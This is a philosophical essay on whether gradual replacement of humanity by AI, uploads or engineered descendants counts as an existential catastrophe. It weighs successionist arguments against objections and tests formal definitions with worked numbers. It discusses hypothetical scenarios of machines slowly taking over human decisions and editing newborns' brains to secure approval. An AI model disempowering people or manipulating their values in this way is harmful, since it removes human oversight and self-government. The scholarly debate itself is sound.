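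This has an awkward consequence for the hundred-step series. Suppose the last sentient being dies at step 70, and unfeeling machines run an empty planet until step 95, when they create billions of happy creatures. Whether humanity has suffered a catastrophe at step 80 then depends on what the machines will do fifteen steps later. If their software lacked the instructions to create those creatures, step 80 would look the same, but the answer would be the opposite. A judge who scored each stage by its visible features therefore couldn't settle the question.

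In the case of the edited descendants, an impartial judge would ignore step 30, where half of the population has stopped being *Homo sapiens*, and ask how well people's lives were going. If their lives never got worse, the series would have no threshold of catastrophe. In the case of the upload heirs, the judgment depends almost entirely on whether uploads are conscious. If they are, the death of the last human at step 100 is a sad event in a thriving society. If they are not, the loss begins when uploads first replace people who would otherwise have been born, and grows from there.

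However, two impartial judges could still disagree about every step, because impartiality does not settle how much a future is worth. On the total view of population ethics, the value of a world is the sum of the welfare in every life, so missing out on a long and happy future is an enormous loss. Greaves points out that the implications of "person-affecting" views are less clear. On these views, roughly, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. People who give strong priority to reducing suffering may not regret an early end, and some think that humanity's early extinction would be good because of the harm we do to animals.

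### The case for stepping aside

If successors could be as good as we are, they could presumably be better. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once we can create artificial beings whose lives go significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should bring our species to an end and leave the planet's resources to them. Shiller assumes that artificial minds could resemble ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the ability to fall in love. He also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave out the defects evolution gave us, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy.

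His argument starts from a principle that most people accept. We should not improve our own lives in ways that lower future generations' quality of life by far more, for example by continuing to heat the climate, even if our choice also affects who will be born. The principle has to cover such choices because large policies change which people meet and when they conceive children, so many of those who suffer from a hotter climate would never have existed under a different policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy that heated the climate was not worse for them.

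Shiller infers that such a policy must be objectionable because it leads to a future with less well-being than another we could have chosen, not because it lowers the well-being of particular people. But then we should have a similar reason to choose a future with more well-being whenever the sacrifice to us is comparatively small. The land, energy and materials that support human lives could support better artificial ones, so Shiller concludes that we should use them for artificial lives instead.

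He does not recommend force or suicide. Each generation could be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He calls replacement the "good and decent thing" for our species to do, but he does not insist that it is a duty, and he allows that people may have a right to go on having children.

Shiller considers the objection that struggle and imperfection give human lives depth. He replies that designers could include whatever amount of imperfection was best, and that evolution is unlikely to have hit on that amount by luck. He answers the suggestion that we should improve ourselves instead by arguing that human bodies are hard to repair and would still need a lot of food and space. Others might want to keep humans for the sake of diversity. He thinks artificial beings could vary more than we do, and that a few small human communities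 would be enough to preserve the species. On this view, it would hardly matter whether the last human died at step 100 or a few villages survived, although many people would consider that the most important difference in the series.

A sceptic could deny that we will ever know whether an artificial mind is conscious, and Shiller regards this position as very reasonable. I think the assumption that people would lose little is at least as vulnerable, because we should count more than lost comfort. Shiller shows at most that the last generations could live pleasantly. If people reasonably care whether humanity continues, its end would be a great loss to them however pleasant their lives were. Shiller treats this attachment as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race, so his argument depends on that comparison.

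The idea also has supporters outside philosophy. Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research company, calls for a "worthy successor". TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes a definition of this as an entity with more capability, intelligence and ability to survive than all of humanity, and "(subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" seems to make moral value a result of the other qualities. That is doubtful, since bacteria are better at surviving than we are, and adding intelligence would not by itself give them a life that could go well or badly.

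Other sympathisers want more from a successor. The astronomer Martin Rees appeared on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, in an episode entitled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. He regards humanity as a stepping stone to artificial minds that will design their own successors, and thinks the real tragedy would be to waste that opportunity. The 2024 blog post *Should The Future Be Human?* lists traits that would make AI a more acceptable heir, including consciousness, a population of distinct individuals, and an interest in art and philosophy. Some kinds of curiosity would be useful for almost any goal, so even a machine built only to make paperclips would need physics, but it might have no use for music.

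It is unclear how many people want humans to be replaced. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, defended digital life in 2015 as the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. It also quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thinks that the people with such beliefs are few but hold influential positions. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports dissent even at a sympathetic gathering, an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors, where the former congressman Brad Carson said that AI could remain just a tool for people.

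### Objections to a posthuman programme

Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, makes a similar argument from genetics and then rejects it. The argument starts from Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, according to which prospective parents should choose the child who can expect the best life out of those they could have. If humanity as a whole has a comparable duty, and posthuman lives would be much better than ours, then humanity should direct enhancement towards a posthuman species. On a strictly impartial view, this duty could even include letting the human species end.

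Rueda's "replacement problem" is that many people would refuse to take part. The programme would then produce two populations living side by side, with new inequalities and perhaps violence between them. A defender might say that a mixed world is still better than one without posthumans. Rueda answers that the programme aims at complete replacement, so a mixed world would have the drawbacks of the attempt without achieving its purpose.

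He also thinks the programme would be unjust between generations, because people alive during the transition would pay for benefits they would never enjoy, with money that could have gone to reducing poverty or limiting climate change. A utilitarian could reply that a good enough posthuman future would outweigh these costs. But a nuclear war or an asteroid could end the project before any posthumans exist. Rueda considers it unfair, and possibly irrational, to impose large costs for such an uncertain return.

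Rueda's "alignment problem" is that we would be designing lives for beings whose values we cannot predict. Nick Bostrom has replied that we already value health, long life and intelligence, so we have reasons of our own to want more of them. But transhumanists also say that we can no more imagine posthuman capacities than a chimpanzee can imagine ours. If so, Rueda argues, we have little basis for predicting what posthumans would care about.

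The replacement problem and the injustice to transitional generations are serious practical objections, but a judge can remove both from the hundred-step series by stipulating that every family joins willingly and every generation benefits. The alignment problem remains, although it gives her a reason to be unsure about step 100 rather than to call it bad. Rueda adds that posthumans might become dissatisfied in turn and seek their own extinction to make way for a still better species. If a better possible successor is always a reason to step aside, the posthumans at step 100 have that reason too.

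### Attachment to humanity as ours

In "The Human Prejudice" (2006), Bernard Williams denies that favouring humans is a prejudice like racism. He argues that humans can matter to us without mattering to the universe, and that we have no cosmic standpoint from which to rank ourselves against other creatures. He imagines wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. If some humans agreed with the aliens, Williams thinks the right question for them would be which side they were on.

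Racists can ask that question too. Williams replies that they usually feel the need to add something, such as a false claim about the other group's intelligence, because skin colour does not look like a reason even to them. "She is a human being" works as a reason in ordinary life with nothing added. This is a fair description of how we talk, but so far we have had no successors to talk about. If uploads could beg for their lives, we might find that "she is a human being" had always meant "she can think and suffer".

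G. A. Cohen gives a reason for attachment that does not depend on taking sides. In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), he argues that we have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when we could replace it with something more valuable. A town that could demolish a fine old library and build a slightly finer one has some reason not to, though a large enough improvement could outweigh that reason.

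Cohen's view has an odd result when applied to the series. Suppose that each step makes the world 1% better, and that a conservative accepts replacement only for a gain of at least 20%. She would refuse each of the hundred steps if they were offered one at a time, but accept a single leap from step 0 to step 100, since a hundred gains of 1% multiply the original value by about 2.7. She could avoid this by saying that small changes do not replace humanity at all, just as repairing a few bricks does not replace a library. But then she has to say how many small changes amount to replacement, which is the sorites problem again.

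In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Samuel Scheffler connects attachment with valuing in general. To value something is partly to want it to last, and much of what we value consists of human activities, such as singing, friendship and telling jokes, that would end with us. This seems right, and it explains why extinction could be a loss to people who will die long before it happens. However, Scheffler's account gives no special importance to biology. The upload heirs, who keep up our songs and jokes, would preserve more of what he describes than the edited descendants, who eventually stop caring about such things.

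Nicholas Agar gives weight to biology. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that experiences that members of one species properly value may have no value for members of another. A posthuman life could therefore be excellent for a posthuman even if humans have no reason to want it. He accepts enhancement within or near the present human range and rejects enhancement far beyond it.

Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, doubts that this appeal to species adds much to the argument. Humans share some values, such as love of their children, but disagree about much else. Their shared values may also include a wish to escape human limits, since people in many societies resent ageing and death. Agar worries that people with very long lives would fear death more or lose their attachment to those they love. Blackford points out that this could happen even if they remained *Homo sapiens* and still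 had children with other humans.

Some people are attached to humanity but would accept a successor as second best. The forum post *Why I am not a successionist* expresses a preference for a future in which our actual descendants slowly spread across the planets over one with a better AI successor and more total well-being. But if extinction were almost inevitable, it would support trying to build a worthy successor. On this ranking, step 100 would be a catastrophe if humans could otherwise have flourished, but a rescue if they would otherwise have left nothing behind.

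Attachment also makes the position of the line depend on who draws it. A parent at step 40 loves her children at step 41, who will love theirs. A judge at step 0 might feel that the people at step 60 are no longer hers, while a judge at step 50 might feel attached to them and begin to worry only at step 90. Neither is mistaken about the facts or the meaning of "ours". An impartial judge who moved from step 0 to step 50 would have no reason to move her line.

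### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

Torres's distinction between Going Extinct, the process, and Being Extinct, the condition that follows, separates three further positions.

On equivalence views, extinction is bad only insofar as the process involves suffering or cuts lives short. Torres mostly accepts such a view. The best argument for it is that once everyone is gone, nobody is left to be harmed by humanity's absence. On further-loss views, Being Extinct is also bad, because it deprives the world of future happiness, art, science or moral agency. Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, although most condemn any violent or involuntary way of bringing it about.

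The three views are easiest to tell apart in a sudden disaster. All three count the disaster as worse as the death toll rises towards 100%. At 100%, the badness stops rising for an equivalence theorist, jumps for a further-loss theorist, and starts to fall for a pro-extinctionist. Derek Parfit, who believed in such a jump, argued that the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%.

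Slow replacement need not cut any lives short, so the rising part of this graph can disappear. If the humans in the upload heirs' story freely choose to have few children, an equivalence theorist has no objection to any step unless the last generations suffer from knowing they are the last. Even then, the badness would lie in their lives, not in the world after them. Henry Sidgwick thought such permissiveness absurd, and called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". An equivalence theorist can ask whom this crime would wrong. I find that question hard to answer, but the difficulty may show only that some losses wrong nobody.

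For further-loss theorists, the size of the jump depends on what the successors carry on. Conscious uploads could continue our happiness, our science and our moral arguments, so the death of the last human might involve no jump at all. Unconscious machines could perhaps complete a theory of physics, but they could not be happy. If such machines replaced us, further-loss theorists who care about unfinished science would therefore see a smaller jump than those who care about future happiness.

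The pro-extinctionist David Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. On this view, replacing humans with uploads who suffer as we do would achieve little. But as Rueda notes, someone could consistently reject creating humans but accept creating posthumans. Ole Martin Moen has argued that radical enhancement might overcome the pessimism behind some objections to having children.

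None of these positions helps much with disorganisation, because the comfortable dependants never go extinct. If losing control is bad for people who neither suffer nor die early, it must be bad for some other reason, perhaps because governing oneself is valuable whether or not one misses it.

### Present standards, later standards or neither

The dependants might reject that suggestion. They live at step 100, so it may seem arrogant to judge their world by our standards.

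Blackford thinks we can only choose by our present desires and values. He discusses Ted Chu, who wants humanity to serve cosmic evolution by creating intelligent beings far beyond our understanding. Blackford asks what could oblige us to adopt such a goal if it served nothing we already cared about, and finds no answer. But our present values may be bad. Blackford himself observes that if our ancestors had foreseen the future, they might have prevented changes we welcome, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos.

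His solution is that our values already include some openness to changing them. People become parents, soldiers or doctors knowing that they will come to care about different things. But they can watch others who have already done so, whereas nobody has yet gone through radical enhancement. So he recommends reaching it through moderate enhancement, pausing repeatedly to assess the changes.

Judging changes by present values is sensible advice for avoiding accidents, but it also describes how the hundred-step series could proceed. If the people at each step judge by the values they have then, they could approve all hundred changes and end up somewhere that everyone at step 0 would have hated. The advice is definite only if it specifies which step's values count as present.

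We would not have to choose between our standards and our successors' if some standard were authoritative for all rational beings. The threshold of catastrophe would then be in the same place whoever judged it. Blackford doubts that the idea of such authority is even coherent. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, argues that the case for becoming posthuman needs a foundation that guarantees some universality in how we and posthumans value things. He concludes that attempts to supply this foundation fail, and that posthumanity is left without moral force.

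That conclusion seems too strong. Humans and posthumans could disagree about music, family and death while agreeing that constant agony is bad, and that agreement would be enough to condemn some futures. It would help much less in judging the world of the comfortable dependants, because none of the disputes about that world concern agony.

### Whether later approval vindicates a change

Suppose that the dependants hold a referendum at step 100, and 99% of them say they are glad machines took over. Their approval doesn't show that nothing terrible happened, because the change altered the standards by which they judge it. The philosopher L. A. Paul raises this problem for personal choices: if an experience will change my preferences, it is unclear whether I should decide by the ones I have now or the ones I will have afterwards. Blackford extends the problem to nations, whose citizens may come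 to welcome results they would once have voted against.

Changing one detail of the story tests the argument from approval. In the changed version, the machines begin at step 50 to adjust every newborn's brain so that the child will grow up to approve of whatever arrangements exist. The referendum still produces a large majority, but it would do so whether the machines kept people in comfort, in cages or in pain.

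People's approval of a change is evidence that it was good only to the extent that they would have withheld approval from something worse. Suppose a judge begins with a 50% credence that the change was good. If people approve of good changes 90% of the time and bad ones 30% of the time, learning that they approve should raise her credence to 75%, which is 0.45 divided by 0.45 + 0.15. If engineers have ensured that people approve in either case, both rates are 100% and her credence should stay at 50%.

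If successors' approval made a change good, rather than being evidence that it was good, it could not help us choose between two programmes whose successors would each approve of their own programme and be horrified by the other. Whichever we chose would turn out to be right. We could also prevent a catastrophe by altering the people who would have to live through it so that they approved, and leaving everything else as it was. Satisfaction may still be worth something to those who feel it. A contented prisoner is probably better off than a miserable one, though his contentment does not justify imprisoning him.

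Our approval of apes evolving into humans is open to the same doubt, because we are the successors and that change gave us our values. We would probably have approved of almost any history that led to creatures like us, so our approval doesn't show that this one was good. The apes' disapproval, if they could have formed it, would not have shown that it was bad either. This weakens an objection sometimes made to people who reject AI successors, that if they endorse this evolution, they should also endorse a faithful simulation that runs the same process faster.

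How much people's approval counts seems to depend on whether they could have found out that the change was a mistake. A doctor who is glad of her training remembers life before it and knows classmates who regret theirs. The edited descendants might be in a similar position if they kept good records and argued openly about each alteration. Their approval would then deserve some weight, though less than the doctor's, because none of them would remember being unedited. Present people's disapproval has to pass the same test, so it is not evidence about this change if they would have condemned any change, good or bad.

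Taken literally, the claim that later approval vindicates a change also has the strange implication that a catastrophe can end without anyone regaining what they lost. The comfortable dependants have lost half their control by step 25, but their values are not half changed until step 60. If they resent their position between those steps and are content with it afterwards, then on this view humanity suffers a catastrophe around step 25 and recovers around step 60, even though the machines still make all the decisions.

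## How existential catastrophe is defined and where the definitions leave the threshold

Published definitions of existential catastrophe do not have this implication, unless contentment is most of what makes a future valuable. They concern how much value an event destroys in the future still open to humanity at a given time. If the comfortable dependants' prospects collapse at step 25, getting used to the collapse does not restore those prospects. But these definitions need a standard for how large the loss has to be, and the main ones give only a vague standard.

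### Losing potential

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential catastrophe is the event that such a risk threatens.

He divides these catastrophes into four classes. Humanity might go extinct early. It might survive but never reach technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature feasibly achievable. It might reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", meaning that the future realises only a small part of the value it could have had and nobody could feasibly put this right. Or it might reach maturity with good prospects and ruin them later.

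Most stories of gradual replacement belong in the third class. One of Bostrom's examples is a wealthy civilisation of machines that have replaced biological minds but lack consciousness, so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth. In another, which he calls ephemeral realisation, a civilisation begins well and then degenerates, perhaps because machine intelligences compete destructively or rival colonists waste the resources of space in a race to claim them. He does not quantify "drastic" or "a small part".

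In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he includes cases where the destruction is nearly complete. He explains losing our potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". "I leave the thresholds vague", he writes in a passage that Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes, but he adds that in such a catastrophe "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains".

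The two halves of Ord's last remark suggest different thresholds. If humanity has lost 60% of its potential, the greater part is gone, but it would be odd to say that very little remains. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, proposes defining existential catastrophe as the loss of "the vast majority" of that potential and using another name for smaller permanent losses. This would move the threshold closer to the second half of Ord's remark but would not make it exact.

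Definitions based on potential also affect the harmless end of the hundred-step series. Ord thinks that if our potential greatly exceeds what we have achieved, an event that locked in the present state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe. He compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child, even though the child may not suffer in the short term. Bostrom similarly thinks that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might be an existential catastrophe. So step 0 is harmless only while something better is still possible, and a judge could not tell whether it is from a description of how people live there.

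### From potential to expected value

The simplest way to measure potential is by the value of the best future that remains possible. Greaves rejects this measure with a case she calls Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humans go extinct, but there is about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it. The best possible future is still as good as it was before the takeover, so on this measure humanity has lost no potential, even though the takeover is the kind of event that the concept of existential catastrophe should include. She adds that perhaps nothing ever becomes strictly impossible, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore even an extinct humanity.

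She also considers measuring potential by how well things would probably go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. This measure also leaves out too much. A permanent dictatorship is frightening largely because people living under it would not, or could not, follow the best course.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, used a similar case to argue that "potential isn't binary". They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a free future is worth 100, an unfree one is worth nothing, and a regime's takeover lowers the chance of a free future from 80% to 1%. Expected value falls from 80 to 1, a loss of about 99%. If the regime later makes escape impossible, most of the remaining expected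 value is lost too, and they count this as a second existential catastrophe. If people escape instead, that is an "existential eucatastrophe", an event after which there is much more expected value than before.

Greaves turns this idea into an exact condition. An event *C* is an existential catastrophe, relative to someone's evidence at a given time, if

EV − EV(*C*) > α × (EV − EV(*X*))

Here EV is the expected value of the world on that evidence, EV(*C*) is what it would be if *C* happened, and *X* is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. *C* must reduce expected value by more than a fraction α of the reduction extinction would cause. If the world's expected value is 100 with humanity and 0 after extinction, and α is 50%, *C* must lower it by more than 50.

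Because the condition compares two differences, it does not require a natural zero on the scale of value. It also allows losses of more than 100%. If humanity's future has an expected value of 100, extinction would leave 0 and permanent misery would leave −40, then the misery is a 140% loss. The condition gives strange results for anyone who thinks extinction would hardly matter. If extinction would only reduce expected value from 100 to 99, an event that reduced it by 0.6 would count as an existential catastrophe at α = 50%. Greaves accepts that the benchmark works only if early extinction would be enormously bad, and that people who deny this probably need a different benchmark.

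She calls the value of α "somewhat vague or arbitrary". She writes that one might take it to be 90%, "but 50% would also be reasonable". She thinks this looseness is desirable because the concept of existential catastrophe is loose in the same way.

### Judging before and after the event

On what Greaves calls an ex post definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value the future would actually have had. Whether a takeover qualifies depends on what happens afterwards. People living just after one could not be certain that it was a catastrophe, because the regime might still fall.

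Under the ex post definition, an everyday act can also be an existential catastrophe. Suppose that helping a stranger across the road slightly changes when people meet and have children, and that a century later one of the people born as a result founds a permanent dictatorship. Helping the stranger would then have caused the loss of most of the future's value. Greaves finds it a little strange to call the act a catastrophe but is not sure that doing so is wrong. Calling it one would not imply that anyone should have spent a fortune preventing it, because for all anyone knew, not helping could have had equally terrible effects.

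Most of what makes extinction or a permanent dictatorship so bad lies in the long future afterwards. A definition that counted only the losses inside an event, as the deaths in a tsunami are part of the tsunami, would therefore exclude these standard examples.

Gradual change makes the difficulty worse. Suppose a failure at any of the hundred steps would have stopped the process for good. In hindsight, each step brought about everything that followed. Someone using the ex post definition might have to count dozens of existential catastrophes, all responsible for much the same loss.

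A definition based on expected value avoids this because it depends only on how a step changes the outlook at the time. But an event can change the outlook either by causing harm or by revealing it. In Greaves's example Secret lock-in, a dictatorship takes over the world, and people hope to overthrow it. Only its inner circle knows that AI technology has made it permanent. The catastrophe seems to be the takeover. Discovering the truth later would be terrible news, but it would not make people's future any worse.

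A definition could get this wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent, and that the future is worth 0 if it is and 100 if it is not. Expected value is 90. One way to assess the discovery is conditioning, which means considering only the possibilities in which people find sound proof that the regime is permanent. Expected value then falls to 0, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. The other way is counterfactual imaging, which means considering what would follow if people came to have such proof, while holding fixed everything the proof does not cause. The proof would not make the regime permanent, so there is still a 90% chance that the regime can fall, in which case the proof is misleading. Expected value stays at 90, which is why Greaves prefers imaging.

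This matters for slow losses of control because the discovery may be the only sudden event. If human influence faded away over a century and a research institute then published a study proving that it could never return, conditioning would make the publication date the most likely candidate for the catastrophe. Greaves doubts that this would lead anyone to suppress the research, since people usually cannot make bad news less likely without also making good news less likely, but the catastrophe would still be misdated.

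### Losing 2% at a time

Greaves also considers a definition that uses objective chances instead of anyone's evidence. She has in mind the chances that figure in everyday explanation and social science, as when John F. Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Such chances can change without anyone noticing. The definition can therefore compare two dates directly. An existential catastrophe occurs between them if

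EV₁ − EV₂ > α × (EV₁ − EV₁(*X*))

where the numbers mark the earlier and later dates, and extinction is imagined at the earlier one. Greaves slightly prefers the version based on evidence, because it is unclear whether biology, psychology or some other science should supply the chances. For a gradual process, though, the version with two dates has an obvious advantage, since it does not require the loss to come from a single event.

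Suppose that each step in the series destroys 2% of the remaining expected value, and that extinction would leave none. After *n* steps, the fraction left is 0.98ⁿ, which is just over half after 34 steps, 49% after 35, and 13% after 100. No single step comes near either value that Greaves suggests for α, so if only single steps count as events, no catastrophe ever occurs.

Between step 0 and step 100, however, about 87% of the expected value is lost, which is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%. The loss would reach 90% only if the series continued to step 114. Two people could therefore agree on every fact and every value, each choose an α from the range that Greaves finds reasonable, and still disagree about whether a catastrophe occurs at all.

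The result also depends on how far apart the two dates are. At α = 50%, they must be at least 35 steps apart for the loss to count as a catastrophe. An inspector who compared conditions every ten steps would find a loss of 18% each time and never report a catastrophe, while one who compared them every 35 steps would report catastrophes at steps 35 and 70. The series contains 66 stretches of exactly 35 steps, from 0–35 to 65–100, and each meets the condition equally well.

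If the definition allows any two dates, it does not exclude a loss just for being slow, but the catastrophe no longer has a clear beginning or end. Convergence Analysis accepts that existential catastrophes can be slow and that people may not notice them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that we think more naturally in terms of events. If life never arises on a planet where it could have, they would sooner say that the planet missed a eucatastrophe than that it suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years. Gradual replacement differs from that example, in which nothing ever happens, because a great deal happens between steps 0 and 100. Historians already use single names for processes that took centuries, such as the decline of the Roman Empire.

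To judge each stage, a judge can keep the first date at step 0 and move only the second. If α is exactly 50%, step 35 is the first catastrophic stage, so the boundary is exact and the tolerance premise is false. But the boundary is exact only because the judge chose an exact value for α. If α could reasonably be anything from 50% to 90%, the borderline cases begin at step 35 and continue beyond the end of the series.

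### The point of no return

In many scenarios of gradual replacement, the chance of turning back declines step by step. Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity recovers control of its institutions and 0 if it does not. At step 0 the chance of recovery is 95%, and it falls by one percentage point at each step until it reaches zero. Half of the original expected value is gone by step 48, when the chance is 47%, and nine tenths is gone by step 86, when the chance is 9%.

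The table shows when the loss since step 0 first exceeds α in the two examples.

| α | Each step destroys 2% of what remains | Chance of recovery falls by one point a step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | step 35 | step 48 |
| 75% | step 69 | step 72 |
| 90% | after the series ends | step 86 |

One could instead ignore α and look for the point of no return, after which recovery is no longer realistically possible. Ord does something like this for disasters with delayed effects, such as climate change. According to Convergence Analysis, his estimates of risk over the next hundred years include disasters that pass the point of no return in that period, even if the worst effects come much later. Cotton-Barratt and Ord reason similarly about an inescapable regime that lasts thousands of years, until a supervolcanic eruption kills everyone. They date the catastrophe to the regime's arrival, because from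 then on something was bound to end humanity eventually.

This sensibly separates the date of the loss from the date of the suffering. In the case of the comfortable dependants, people can still reverse half of all important decisions at step 25. But if the machines had become impossible to remove at step 10, most of the expected value might have been lost by then, even though daily life had barely changed.

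But "realistically possible" is also vague. A patient with a 9% chance of surviving an operation may well consider recovery realistically possible, so perhaps step 86 is too early. The chance is 5% at step 90 and 1% at step 94, as in the dictatorship with the narrow escape hatch. The only sharp change comes at step 95, when recovery becomes impossible. A judge who measured potential by the best possible future would have to place the entire loss at step 95, even though that step lowers the chance of recovery by no more than any earlier step.

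### A slide that everyone foresees

Both examples assume that the decline was not predictable at the start. A rational person cannot expect her estimate of expected value to fall, because if she did, she would already have lowered it. If she puts the chance of recovery at 95% today but is sure she will put it at 94% tomorrow, she should put it at 94% now. For the chance to fall at every step, humanity must be repeatedly unlucky, as if each step were a coin toss that moved the chance up or down by one point, and the coin kept landing the wrong way.

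If the judge knows at step 0 that humanity will take all hundred steps, her starting estimate already includes the loss. The following calculation uses the first example, in which about 13 out of 100 remains after the last step, and assumes that nothing is lost if humanity never takes the first step.

- If she thinks the slide has a 50% chance of happening, expected value at step 0 is about 57. The completed slide reduces it by 77%.
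- If she thinks it has a 90% chance, expected value at step 0 is about 22. The completed slide reduces it by 40%, which is no longer a catastrophe even at α = 50%.
- If she is certain of it, expected value is 13 from the beginning and never falls.

At α = 50%, the slide does not count as an existential catastrophe if its initial probability is above about 85%. It seems wrong for a disaster to lose this status because people could foresee it.

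Greaves discusses the related problem of "old catastrophes". If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, then by 2023 it is part of the evidence, and supposing that it happened changes nothing. One reply she considers is that it *was* an existential catastrophe relative to the evidence people had before it happened. This works for a coup that surprised everyone. But if the slide was already likely at step 0, the judge would have to find an earlier time when it was unlikely, and perhaps there was none.

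Definitions based on potential can be too broad. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom's definition compares us with the most optimistic future we could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. A foreseen gradual decline would certainly count, but so would missing a wonderful future that was never likely.

The choice between the two may matter less than it seems. A future without the slide is worth 87 points more than a future with it, however likely the slide is. If the slide is 90% likely, completing it is not an existential catastrophe at α = 50%, but escaping it would raise expected value from 22 to 100. Greaves notes that avoiding a nearly certain bad outcome can count as a eucatastrophe even though the outcome itself does not count as a catastrophe. People would have the same reason to prevent the slide, although a policy that covered only existential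 catastrophes would leave it out.

### Permanence

Greaves's preferred definition adds that the loss must be permanent. She explains why with a deliberately unrealistic case. During this century, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people who live in torment, more than are expected to live from 2200 onwards. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. This could reduce expected value as much as extinction would. But the disasters people actually fear would lower the value of the whole future, so she thinks it may be useful to restrict the definition to those.

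Greaves distinguishes two senses of "permanent" loss. Measured from today, the torment is a permanent loss, because nothing that happens after 2200 can undo it. In the second sense, a loss is permanent only if, from each later date, the future is still much worse than it would have been. The sadist's case doesn't meet this condition, because the future from 2200 onwards is not much worse.

On the second reading, a long but temporary loss of human control would not be an existential catastrophe. That seems right if the loss lasts a thousand years and a million good years follow. It seems less clearly right if humanity then has only another thousand years. And if humans regained control only in the last few years before a natural extinction, that would hardly make the loss temporary in any sense that matters. So anyone who requires permanence also has to decide how much of the remaining future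 the loss must cover, which is another question of degree.

Requiring permanence also brings back the problem of escape. Suppose people overthrow the dictatorship despite having only a 1% chance. Cotton-Barratt and Ord object to Bostrom's definition that it would be very odd to have called the takeover an existential catastrophe, since the loss of potential turned out not to be permanent. The same objection applies to a permanent loss of expected value if "permanent" means that the loss actually lasts. Judging permanence by the probabilities that held just after the takeover avoids the objection. On that evidence, the expected value of the future from any later date onward was far lower than before the takeover, so the takeover was a catastrophe and the escape was a eucatastrophe.

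### When the exact value of α would not matter

The vagueness of α would be harmless if no realistic future fell in the disputed range. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) quotes Bostrom as writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously in value. The paper calls a strong version of the first case Dichotomy, in which almost all the probability lies in two clusters, one near zero value and one at some high value, and nothing we do can move the future outside them.

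One argument for Dichotomy is that good futures draw in any civilisation that comes close enough, as a planet's gravity captures nearby objects. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might keep improving until it achieved 90%. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this is implausible, partly because an immortal dictator might learn what was morally valuable and not care. It also argues that different groups may divide up future resources, in which case some could use their share well and others badly.

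Another argument is that value has an upper limit, so that any reasonably good future comes close to it. This can make the threshold come much later. Suppose each step in the series reduces total welfare by 2%, and value is the hyperbolic tangent of welfare, a function that rises steeply at first and then levels off just below 1. If welfare starts at 3 units, it takes until step 85 to lose half of the value, compared with step 35 when value is proportional to welfare. The early steps reduce value only slightly because humanity starts with more welfare than it needs to be near the limit.

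Even if Dichotomy were true, a definition based on expected value would still be vague. The second example already has only two possible outcomes, worth 100 and 0, neither of them borderline. An ex post definition would give the same result at 50% and 90%. But the probability of the good outcome can still fall one point at a time, and expected value falls with it.

### Replacing value with description

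Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord have both suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition, one without evaluative terms, might have advantages. Such a definition could make existential risk easier to discuss in scientific settings that discourage explicit talk of value. Disagreement about what is valuable would also affect it differently than it would an evaluative definition.

Greaves is not persuaded that either consideration favours a descriptive definition. Scientists can study a particular danger, such as AI helping a regime entrench itself, in descriptive terms, and use the evaluative concept to explain why the danger deserves study. People with different values can share a descriptive definition and disagree about how bad an existential catastrophe would be, or share an evaluative one and disagree about which events qualify. She does not think either arrangement is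 clearly better for discussion.

Permanent disempowerment is a good test of this reply. The forum post *Levels of Doom* says that some people take "disempowerment" to imply extinction, while others imagine a fairly pleasant future. A descriptive definition could count it as an existential catastrophe if humans can reverse fewer than 10% of important decisions. The two groups could then agree on whether a catastrophe had happened to humans who live comfortably as dependants. They would still disagree about whether anyone should have prevented it, which is probably what they wanted to discuss.

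Descriptive definitions can also be imprecise. Bostrom regards his first two classes, extinction and permanent stagnation, as purely descriptive. But he defines stagnation as never reaching technological maturity, and maturity as having capabilities "close to the maximum", without saying how close. Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider a more precise definition, in which an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. This definition has few borderline cases as long as it is clear who our descendants are, but it never applies to the comfortable dependants. Whether it applies to the upload heirs depends on whether uploads count as descendants.

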